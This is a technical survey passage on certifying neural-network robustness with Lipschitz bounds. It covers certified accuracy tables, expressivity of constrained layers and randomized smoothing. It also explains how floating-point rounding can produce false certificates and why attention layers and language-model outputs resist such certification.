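| Offset u | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
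| √2/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| √2 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4√2 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16√2 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

All five networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, yet their certified accuracy at 108/255 ranges from 3.3% to 47.9%. Larger offsets reduce clean accuracy, and the largest also reduces certified accuracy.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the temperature to control the same trade-off in networks that label every pixel of an image. These networks have parallel branches. Concatenating the outputs of N 1-Lipschitz branches can raise the Lipschitz constant to √N, and adding them can raise it to N, so the network divides the concatenated output by √N and the sum by N.

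### Certified accuracy on image collections

Published results are hard to compare because researchers use different architectures and training times. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven types of layer with the same architecture, loss and training time (24 hours on one graphics processor). They tried up to four network sizes per layer type and certified a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

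| Images | Best layer type | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy of the weakest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SOC | 76.9% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SOC | 47.3% | 34.9% | 30.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LOT | 32.5% | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| Imagenette | CPL | 86.5% | 82.4% | 75.8% |

The last column uses the best network size for each layer type. No layer type did best on every dataset. SOC, which builds orthogonal filters from a truncated exponential series, did best on two of the small-image datasets but fell behind on Imagenette's larger images. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it combined high certified accuracy with modest time and memory use. The largest networks often did worse than the second largest because they completed fewer epochs in 24 hours.

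Accuracy has risen considerably since then. Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with Lai and colleagues' 2025 network, BRONet, and with the earlier LiResNet. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Images and radius | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
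| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, artificial images added | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, artificial images added | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, so the 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks. They report a 3% improvement on ImageNet at the smaller radius over a BRONet trained without artificial images. Over the BRONet in the table, the improvement is half a percentage point, and their network has about 23 times as many parameters. The gain at radius 1 is clearer.

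Making networks even larger may still help. Making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 of ImageNet's classes, though adding layers stopped helping at about 64.

These radii are small for large images. For the 224 by 224 colour image used earlier, a Euclidean radius of 1 doesn't cover even a one-step change to every value, and a radius of 36/255 covers less than a tenth of that change. Within the same radius, a change confined to a few pixels can alter each value by much more.

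Ordinary classifiers are still far more accurate than LipNeXt on clean ImageNet images. LipNeXt reaches 57.0%, while the best ordinary classifiers, helped by much larger training sets, had passed 90% by 2022. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers exceed 99%, the difference is about 6 percentage points.

### Whether the constraint costs expressive power

Huster and colleagues objected in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) that limiting each layer's norm restricts what a network can compute. If so, part of the accuracy gap would be unavoidable.

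The absolute value is the simplest example. Scaling both weight matrices of the earlier network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) to norm 1 gives |x|/2, and no other weights do better with one hidden layer. Adding layers doesn't help. The slope can be 1 or −1 everywhere only if no layer shrinks a change in its input, so every ReLU whose input changes has to stay on. A network whose ReLUs never switch is linear, so it can't compute |x|.

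A ReLU network can assign the same labels under the Lipschitz restriction, because dividing each weight matrix by its norm, and rescaling the biases to match, shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The classifier therefore loses margin, and so certified radius, where its layers can't reach the full slope the restriction allows.

Activations that sort their inputs recover the lost slope. For example, MaxMin takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. It maps (x, −x)/√2 to (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 then gives |x|. Hu and colleagues show that taking absolute values between suitable orthogonal matrices has the same effect as sorting.

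ReLU also works if the layer adds its input back to the result, since x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. CPL layers generalize this to

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Each ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so the eigenvalues of the layer's derivative lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

Brau and colleagues report that Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that norm-limited networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function. Such networks can match any two values that the Lipschitz limit allows at two points, and the maximum or minimum of two such networks is another one. The proof combines enough of them to approximate the whole function. It uses the largest-change norm and doesn't directly apply to the Euclidean norm. In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved a similar result for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks that add their inputs back. Both theorems cover functions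 with one output. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for functions with several outputs, which would include most classifiers because they normally output one score per class.

The largest-change norm makes ordinary activations more restrictive. Under this norm, the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix may add up to at most 1. Consider

max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2.

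The two terms on the right are each within the limit, but adding them requires a weight row that sums to 2. Adding layers doesn't help if each activation acts on a single number. For the output to reach the full slope allowed, every neuron that contributes to it would have to depend only on the larger input, and no weighted sum in the first layer can do that. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove more general limits of this kind in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. Sorting avoids the problem because it compares the two numbers directly. Under the Euclidean norm, absolute values are enough because the two terms can come from an orthogonal matrix.

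The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, observed that the best Lipschitz-limited networks tended to underfit, or fit even their training data poorly. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) likewise found that fitting the training data was harder than generalizing from it.

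The measurements suggest that the constraint explains only a small part of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10. The AOL network with the smallest offset reached 79.8%, compared with 83.4% for the unconstrained network, though this comparison is rough because the architectures differ. AOL's accuracy fell to 70.4% only when the network was trained for a larger margin. In LipNeXt, replacing absolute values with MaxMin changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by only half a percentage point.

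Lack of data also limits certified accuracy. Quadrupling the number of parameters in a LipNeXt raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and used artificial images to counter it. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. The remaining gap is much larger on ImageNet, and these experiments don't separate the effects of the constraint, the margin and the data.

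### Controllers and regression

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its labels, but a controller's outputs have physical units, so rescaling them changes what the controller does. Suppose a vehicle has to change its steering by 5 degrees when an obstacle moves by 1 metre. No controller with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in those units can do this, whatever activation functions it uses. The engineer has to allow a constant of at least 5, for example by multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by 5.

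The output gap is also less flexible than a score margin because the safety limit is fixed. If steering must stay below 30 degrees and the verified commands reach 25 degrees, the gap is 5 degrees and the extension radius is 1 metre. Training the controller to stay below 20 degrees would double the radius, but the vehicle might then turn too slowly. Learned barrier functions involve a similar conflict.

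There is little experimental evidence on how much such limits reduce performance. Brau and colleagues describe one use outside classification, in which Massi and colleagues simulate audio circuits with networks that model the nonlinear components. The simulation repeats a calculation until the values settle, which is certain to happen if each repetition brings any two sets of values closer together. A Lipschitz-limited network can guarantee this by construction, unlike an ordinary network. The example shows that the constraint is useful for regression, but it doesn't measure the constraint's effect on a controller's safety or accuracy.

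### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing gives a known Lipschitz constant without changing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets a particular label, and let Ψ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Then Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any classifier.

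This holds even if the original classifier is discontinuous. Suppose it takes one input x and outputs "yes" whenever x is positive. A noisy copy of x is positive with probability p(x) = Ψ(x/σ), so Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) = x/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ.

If the two most likely labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)).

For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.64.

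For a large network, the probabilities have to be estimated from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same label, its probability is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the resulting radius is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.90 for 100,000. This use of sampling is sounder than CLEVER's because the Lipschitz constant is proven and only the probabilities are estimated. A certificate can still be wrong if the samples are unrepresentative.

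Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates from randomized smoothing too high for critical security applications. They say the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. Prach and colleagues mention up to 100,000 runs and rule the method out for real-time use. However, they also say that smoothing achieves state-of-the-art robustness when combined with a step that removes the noise before classification.

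Smoothing can't directly extend an existing verified result, because its guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, while the verifier analysed the original network. The two can label the same input differently. An engineer would have to verify the averaged classifier instead, but it has no explicit formula to analyse.

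## Tests of guarantees under floating-point rounding

The extension proof treats a network as a function in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Most networks run in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Rounding can change the result of each addition or multiplication by up to one part in 17 million. These small errors invalidate the proof's central step because a network computed with rounding is not a Lipschitz function.

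For example, a computer might keep three significant decimal digits and calculate f(x) = x + 100. The exact function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For the inputs 0.499 and 0.501, the exact outputs are 100.499 and 100.501, but the computer returns 100 and 101. These outputs differ by 1, although the inputs differ by only 0.002. As with a class label, the jump remains however close the inputs are on either side of 0.5, so no L would work if inputs could be arbitrarily close. A real computer has only finitely many inputs, so some L works for all of them, but it is far too large to be useful.

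Now suppose outputs up to 100.8 are safe and a verifier has checked the inputs from 0 to 0.2. The output gap is 0.6 and L is 1, so the extension radius is 0.6. The input 0.6 is within that radius, since it is 0.4 from the checked inputs, and its exact output of 100.6 is safe. But the computer returns 101, which is over the limit.

Rounding also affects the certifier, the program that computes L and compares it with the gap. A certifier that uses exact arithmetic avoids its own rounding errors, but its proof still applies only to a network that doesn't round.

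### Exact arithmetic in the certifier

The certifier by Leino and colleagues, which approved tied scores at any distance, also sometimes miscalculated L. Tobler and colleagues found that rounding could make it return a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very small weights, which implies an unlimited radius. A separate programming error made the constant far too small for some networks. For one such digit classifier, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found an image within that distance that the network classified differently.

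Their own certifier stores numbers as exact fractions. It uses Gram iteration to bound the spectral norms from above. To keep the fractions short, it truncates intermediate results to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the truncation error. Their Dafny proof shows that if the program approves an output, the network, evaluated in exact arithmetic, gives the same label to every input within the stated distance. The proof assumes some standard facts of linear algebra and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

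The exact calculation loses almost no precision. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the program certified 95.74% of the test images at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. Attacks changed the answer for enough images to show that at most about 97.5% are robust at that distance. The main drawback is the time needed to compute the bounds, which was 20 minutes for a network that classifies pictures of clothing and hours for one that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Each output then takes about 8 milliseconds to check.

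### False certificates for rounded networks

A global Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how quickly a network's scores change, and the overestimate might be large enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this by looking for false certificates on the three image classifiers used by Tobler and colleagues. A certificate is false if the rounded network gives a different label to some input within the certified distance.

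Murray first searched for false certificates at any distance, however small, using images close to the boundary between two classes. Murray found them for all three networks and stopped after collecting 30 for each. The certified radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. They rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009 with float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, and fell to at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ with float64, which keeps 53. An exact calculation confirmed every case.

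These radii are far too small to matter for most uses. The standard radii for the three networks are 0.3 for digits, 0.25 for clothing and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. A second search therefore started from ordinary test images certified at the standard radii and looked for other images with ordinary pixel values that would get a different label, but found none.

We'd expect this result, although a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists. To make a certificate false, the rounding errors must exceed the amount by which the image passed the check plus the amount by which L overestimates the change in the scores. For most test images, these amounts are much larger than the rounding errors of a normally trained float32 network.

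However, Murray also shows that someone who controls a network's weights can cause false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii. A certifier that analyzes only the exact network cannot detect this. Using a larger L doesn't solve the problem, because the allowance L × distance shrinks to zero as the inputs get closer together, while the rounding error does not.

### The corrected condition

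The repair is to keep the exact network's Lipschitz bound and add a separate allowance for rounding. Let m(x) be the winning class's lead over a rival in exact arithmetic, and let m̂(x) be the lead that the computer obtains. Let L bound how quickly the exact lead can change. Suppose rounding changes the lead by at most E₀ at the original input x, and by at most E anywhere within distance ε of it. Then for any input x′ in that neighbourhood,

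m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E

≥ m(x) − Lε − E

≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − Lε − E.

The first line moves from the rounded network to the exact one, where the Lipschitz condition holds. The second line applies that condition, and the third returns to the rounded network at x. The label therefore can't change if

m̂(x) > Lε + E₀ + E

for every rival class. Murray proves this condition for classifiers, and L can be either a global bound or a local one that holds throughout the neighbourhood.

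For a verified region, one rounding allowance is enough if the output enclosure already contains the exact outputs. The new inputs are safe if the gap exceeds Lκ + E, where κ is the distance to the farthest new input and E now bounds how far rounding can move the outputs. Rounding reduces the extension radius from gap/L to (gap − E)/L. In the three-digit example, E is 0.5, so the radius falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the proof extends to 0.3 instead of 0.8.

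If the gap is smaller than E, a proof about the exact network doesn't guarantee that the rounded network is safe, even on inputs inside the verified region.

To find E, Murray follows the errors through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the values entering a layer have a Euclidean length of at most r in exact arithmetic, and rounding has already moved them by at most D. For a ReLU layer with weight matrix W, the error in its output is at most

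(‖W‖ + κₙ‖|W|‖) D + κₙ‖|W|‖ r,

plus small terms for the biases and for numbers very close to zero. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, and |W| is the same matrix with all its minus signs removed. The signs have to go because two large terms can cancel while their rounding errors add up. The factor κₙ is (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, where n is the number of values entering the layer and u is the largest relative error of one operation. For 784 inputs in float32, κₙ is about 0.00005.

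The first part of the formula is the error from earlier layers, amplified by the current layer. The second part is new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers being rounded. A ReLU adds no rounding error because it either copies its input or returns zero. The calculation starts with D = 0 and r = ‖x‖ + ε, so the result holds for every input in the neighbourhood. The certifier also has to confirm that no number overflows the format, because the formula fails if one does.

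These bounds assume the worst case at every layer, so they can greatly overstate the errors. Before a network goes into use, its designer can tighten them by running it on x in both float32 and float64. The float32 error at x is at most the difference between the two outputs plus a bound on float64's much smaller error. The float64 run also shows how large the numbers in each layer are, which gives a smaller r for the whole neighbourhood.

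Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found, with or without the measurements.

### The cost in certified accuracy and time

Murray compared the exact-arithmetic check with the corrected one on six networks, all trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. Besides the three image collections, the tests used HIGGS, which contains particle physics data with 28 values per event, and EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters sorted into 62 or 47 classes. The table gives certified accuracy for float32 networks and times on a laptop processor. The time per input is for the corrected check, first without measurements and then with them.

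| Data and radius | Exact arithmetic | Corrected | Corrected, with measurements | Computing the norms | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 5.5 s | 2.0 / 5.3 ms |
| Fashion MNIST clothing, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 10.3 s | 3.8 / 9.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 19.5 s | 5.7 / 14.3 ms |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 192.4 s | 4.1 / 13.9 ms |
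| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 18.4 s | 3.5 / 8.0 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 90.8 s | 7.7 / 16.4 ms |

Five of the six networks lose less than 4 percentage points of certified accuracy, and using measurements recovers much of that loss. The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy without measurements and about a quarter with them.

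The CIFAR-10 result is due to the inputs rather than the size of the network, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than 1 point. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz allowance Lε depends on the radius. CIFAR-10 images are longer vectors with a smaller certified radius, so their length is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding allowance is slightly larger than Lε for CIFAR-10 but only 8% of Lε for EMNIST.

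Width has a smaller effect. When Murray widened the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons on HIGGS, the loss in the share of certified inputs, whether or not the label was correct, rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

The choice of number format matters much more. In float64, the corrected check certified the same inputs as the exact-arithmetic check on every network, but in float16 it certified none. An engineer who can run a network of this kind in float64 may therefore be able to account for rounding without losing any certificates.

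Murray's program also computed the norms much faster than the certifier by Tobler and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, it took 19.5 seconds, while the certifier took tens of hours using exact fractions. Murray's program runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven bound on the rounding error. Its results agree with the exact ones to within a few parts in 100 billion.

### Comparison with ERAN

According to Murray, ERAN is the only other public verifier that accounts for rounding and works on networks of this size. It passes linear bounds on each neuron through the network instead of using a Lipschitz constant, and it limits the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the change. Murray therefore tested ERAN on a smaller neighbourhood that fits inside the Euclidean one, which makes verification easier.

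ERAN's own float32 setting also does the verifier's calculations in float32, which makes its bounds very loose. It certified 90.46% of the digits correctly but at most 0.02% of the inputs on each of the other four image networks. To make the comparison fairer, Murray modified ERAN to calculate in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the network. The modified version doesn't fully account for rounding errors in additions, so its results are somewhat too favourable to ERAN.

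| Data | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 with measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | Modified ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

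On CIFAR-10, ERAN has higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz check in exact arithmetic, but loses more than 90% of it when rounding error is included. Murray attributes this to where each method allows for rounding. The Lipschitz check subtracts one total allowance from the score margin, whereas ERAN widens the result of every multiplication in its analysis, and the widening compounds from layer to layer.

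The Lipschitz check was also faster. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

These results don't show that the Lipschitz check is better for networks in general, because the check depends on the global Lipschitz bound, and training had made that bound small in all five networks. For the ordinary convolutional network that Prach and Lampert trained, Lipschitz bounds certified no images, so a rounding correction would have no certificates to preserve.

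### Differences between computers

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds to 100 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, so the order can differ between machines and even between two runs on the same machine.

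Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic and still be unsound for the deployed network, because of differences in floating-point precision and the order of operations. All the verifiers they tested had this weakness. Doing the verifier's calculations exactly doesn't help, since the proof still applies to the exact network. They conclude that verification has to take the deployment environment into account.

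Murray's correction does this in part. Its error formula for sums holds for any order of addition, although the Rocq proof covers only one order. The engineer still has to know the number format and the rounding rules. For example, TensorFlow, a common library for running networks, replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which the main theorem doesn't allow. Murray ran the networks with other software and derived larger error bounds for TensorFlow's behaviour, but hasn't yet checked those bounds in Rocq. The theory also excludes activations whose calculation involves rounding, such as tanh, and the special operations of some graphics processors and AI chips.

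No certifier described here has both a proof that accounts for the network's rounding and verified program code. Tobler and colleagues verified their code, but their proof assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic. Murray's theorems cover the rounded network, but the Python program that applies them is unverified. Murray used generative AI to help write the proofs and the program. Rocq checks the proofs however they were written, although people still have to check that the theorems and assumptions are the right ones. Users have to rely on Murray's audit of the program and on tests in which its exact-arithmetic part reproduced the verified certifier's results on the three image networks.

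### Software verifiers on Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly. Software verifiers analyse every operation in a program, including its rounding, so in principle they need no separate error allowance. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight verifiers on 912 problems written in C, giving each tool 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

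The collection includes 108 properties of 18 networks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The networks have two to four inputs, one output and two layers of 4 to 24 neurons, with at most about 1,900 parameters each. Every property requires that the output not exceed a stated limit when each input is between −1.6 and −1.4.

Manino and colleagues used the extension argument to write the 54 safe properties. With k inputs, the corners of the input region are 0.1√k from its centre, so the output can exceed its value at the centre by at most 0.1√k. The three limits for each network are the output at the centre plus one, two or four times that amount. For the 54 unsafe properties, they ran each network on 10 million random inputs and set limits at or below the highest output they found.

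| Tool | Correct answers out of 108 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 55 | 51% |
| ESBMC | 16 | 15% |
| Pinaka | 14 | 13% |
| 2LS, CPAChecker, DIVINE, PeSCo and UAutomizer | 0 | 0% |

None of the tools gave a wrong answer on these properties. In the remaining cases they gave no answer, usually because they ran out of time or memory. Ten of ESBMC's 16 answers were for the smallest networks, which have fewer than 80 parameters. For larger networks, it found violations but never proved a property safe.

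CBMC's score calls for some caution because about a quarter of its verdicts on the full collection were wrong. Each time, it reported a violation in a safe program, which wastes an engineer's time but doesn't certify an unsafe program. PeSCo made the more serious error, declaring ten unsafe programs safe. ESBMC made no errors in the main test, which used the tools' 2024 versions. Its 2025 version solved more of the full collection, 231 problems instead of 162, but got ten wrong. The 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

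The labels are less certain for properties with the strictest limits. If a safe property allows a rise of exactly 0.1√k, the Lipschitz argument leaves no margin for rounding error, so it guarantees the label only when the network is evaluated in exact arithmetic. If an unsafe property's limit equals the highest sampled output, the samples don't prove a violation, although a higher output probably exists between them.

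A Lipschitz check that allows for rounding should easily prove the other 36 safe properties. Their margins exceed what the exact argument needs by at least 0.1√2, or about 0.14, and float32 errors in such small networks should be far smaller than that. One run of the network at the centre and a rounding bound would then be enough to prove each property. Murray's theorem doesn't yet apply to these networks because their layers add their inputs back to their outputs, but Murray expects that extending it would require only one more error term.

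## Transformers, language models and changed weights

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than the networks in the earlier experiments. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The transformer then passes these vectors through many layers. Its attention layers multiply the vectors by one another as well as by trained weights, and those products can grow without limit.

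### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the token vectors in the sequence, multiplied by a trained matrix V. For token i, the weight on token j is proportional to exp(xᵢᵀAᵀxⱼ), where A is another trained matrix, and the weights add up to 1.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is shortest when each token is a single number and V is 1. The output for token i is then

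fᵢ = Σ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a xᵢ xⱼ).

If xᵢ is 0, every exponential is 1, so all n tokens get equal weight and fᵢ is their mean. Moving xᵢ slightly away from 0 shifts the weight towards the tokens on one side. The derivative of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ at that point is

1/n + a × (variance of the tokens).

The variance is unbounded, so no single Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs. For the tokens 0, s and −s with a = 1, the derivative is (1 + 2s²)/3, which equals 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

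Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the product of two tokens with the squared distance between them. This version has a global Lipschitz constant for any fixed sequence length, but only if the two trained matrices that make up A are equal. According to *LipsFormer* (2023), this restriction makes the model perform worse. LipsFormer instead compares tokens by the angle between them.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

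Standard attention does have a Lipschitz constant if no token vector is longer than some R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens it is at most

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)^(1/2)

under the Euclidean norm. Models that generate text use masked attention, where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. For these, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1.

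Token length matters most in this formula. If both matrices have norm 1 and there are 100 tokens, the unmasked bound is 39 for R = 1 and about 8,300 for R = 15.5. Tokens in one layer of BERT, an older language model, had an average length of about 15.5. The bound grows only with the square root of the sequence length, and Castin and colleagues showed that some inputs reach this growth rate at practical lengths.

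In most transformers, an engineer can compute R from the trained parameters alone, because the model rescales every token vector before it enters an attention layer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) also points out that a model has finitely many possible inputs, so their size is always bounded.

However, the rescaling step has its own Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues note that the usual version amplifies changes without limit as a token's entries approach the same value. Software prevents division by zero by adding a small number ε under a square root, which limits the amplification to about 1/√ε. A typical ε of 0.00001 still allows changes to be amplified about 316 times.

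*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) combines such bounds into a single bound for a whole transformer, from the embeddings to the output. Each block adds its input to its result, so a block with Lipschitz constant L before this addition contributes a factor of 1 + L. If 12 attention blocks each had a bound of 39 and nothing else amplified changes, the product would be 40¹², about 1.7 × 10¹⁹.

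Typical text seems to be far from the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants for passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news collection, and found that they grew roughly with the fourth root of the passage length. In a trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they could grow faster than the square root of the length because longer passages also had larger token vectors. These constants were measured at sampled inputs, so they can't replace L in a proof.

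### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture to make a useful bound at least possible. In a network with N layers, each block outputs (N − 1)/N times its input plus 1/N times the result of the calculation inside it, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if that calculation's is. They also divided the attention products by a larger number, removed the rescaling steps and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

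The algorithm first bounds the size of the vectors in each layer, because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on the size of its inputs. It then combines the layers' constants into the final bound.

The largest networks had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
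| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 reduces accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text, and the resulting bound is too large to be useful for extending a proof. With an output gap of 10, it gives a radius of 10⁻²⁶³, far below the smallest positive float32 number, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

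The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound. In one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case, but small activations on one batch don't prove that the constant is smaller. They left tighter bounding methods such as LipSDP to future work.

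Keeping the Lipschitz bound low hurt performance much less on a small task. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the tokens correctly. Its loss was 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

Even the bound of 10 gives only a small radius for the large network, because of the norm in which the bound is stated. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. If a language model scores 50,000 tokens, an embedding change of size r can change the scores by an RMS of up to 10r, which is a Euclidean length of about 2,236r. The top token's lead can shrink by up to √2 times that, or about 3,162r. A lead of 5 therefore guarantees the same next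 token only for embedding changes of up to about 0.0016.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists several projects that use Lipschitz control to certify transformers for images. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz-bounded transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

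### Measuring the distance between texts

A certificate with a radius of 0.0016 around a prompt's embeddings would be correct, but it probably wouldn't cover any other prompt. Users can enter only whole tokens, not points between their embeddings. The embeddings in the 145-million-parameter networks have an RMS of at most 1, and two unrelated vectors of that size are about 1.4 apart.

Text needs a distance that counts the changes people can make to it. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that uses a form of edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. The method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance, so one run of the network certifies its result against up to a certain number of edits.

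Such a certificate covers many texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token passage has about 5 million variants with one token replaced and about 12 trillion with two replaced.

Edit distance doesn't track meaning. Deleting one word turns "do not open the valve" into "do open the valve", and a classifier of dangerous instructions ought to treat the two differently, but a certificate covering one edit would prove that it gives them the same label. A paraphrase can be ten edits away, and the certificate wouldn't cover it.

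### Harmful text has no measurable gap

The extension proof also needs an unsafe region and a distance from it. For ACAS Xu, the unsafe region is defined by a few inequalities between five scores. A language model's scores only rank possible next tokens, and almost any token can occur in both harmful and harmless text. Whether a reply is harmful depends on the whole sequence and often on the situation in which someone reads it.

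Generating a reply also introduces jumps. At each step, the program uses the scores to pick a token, then adds it to the input for the next step. A tiny change in the scores can change which token it picks, and the rest of the reply may then be very different.

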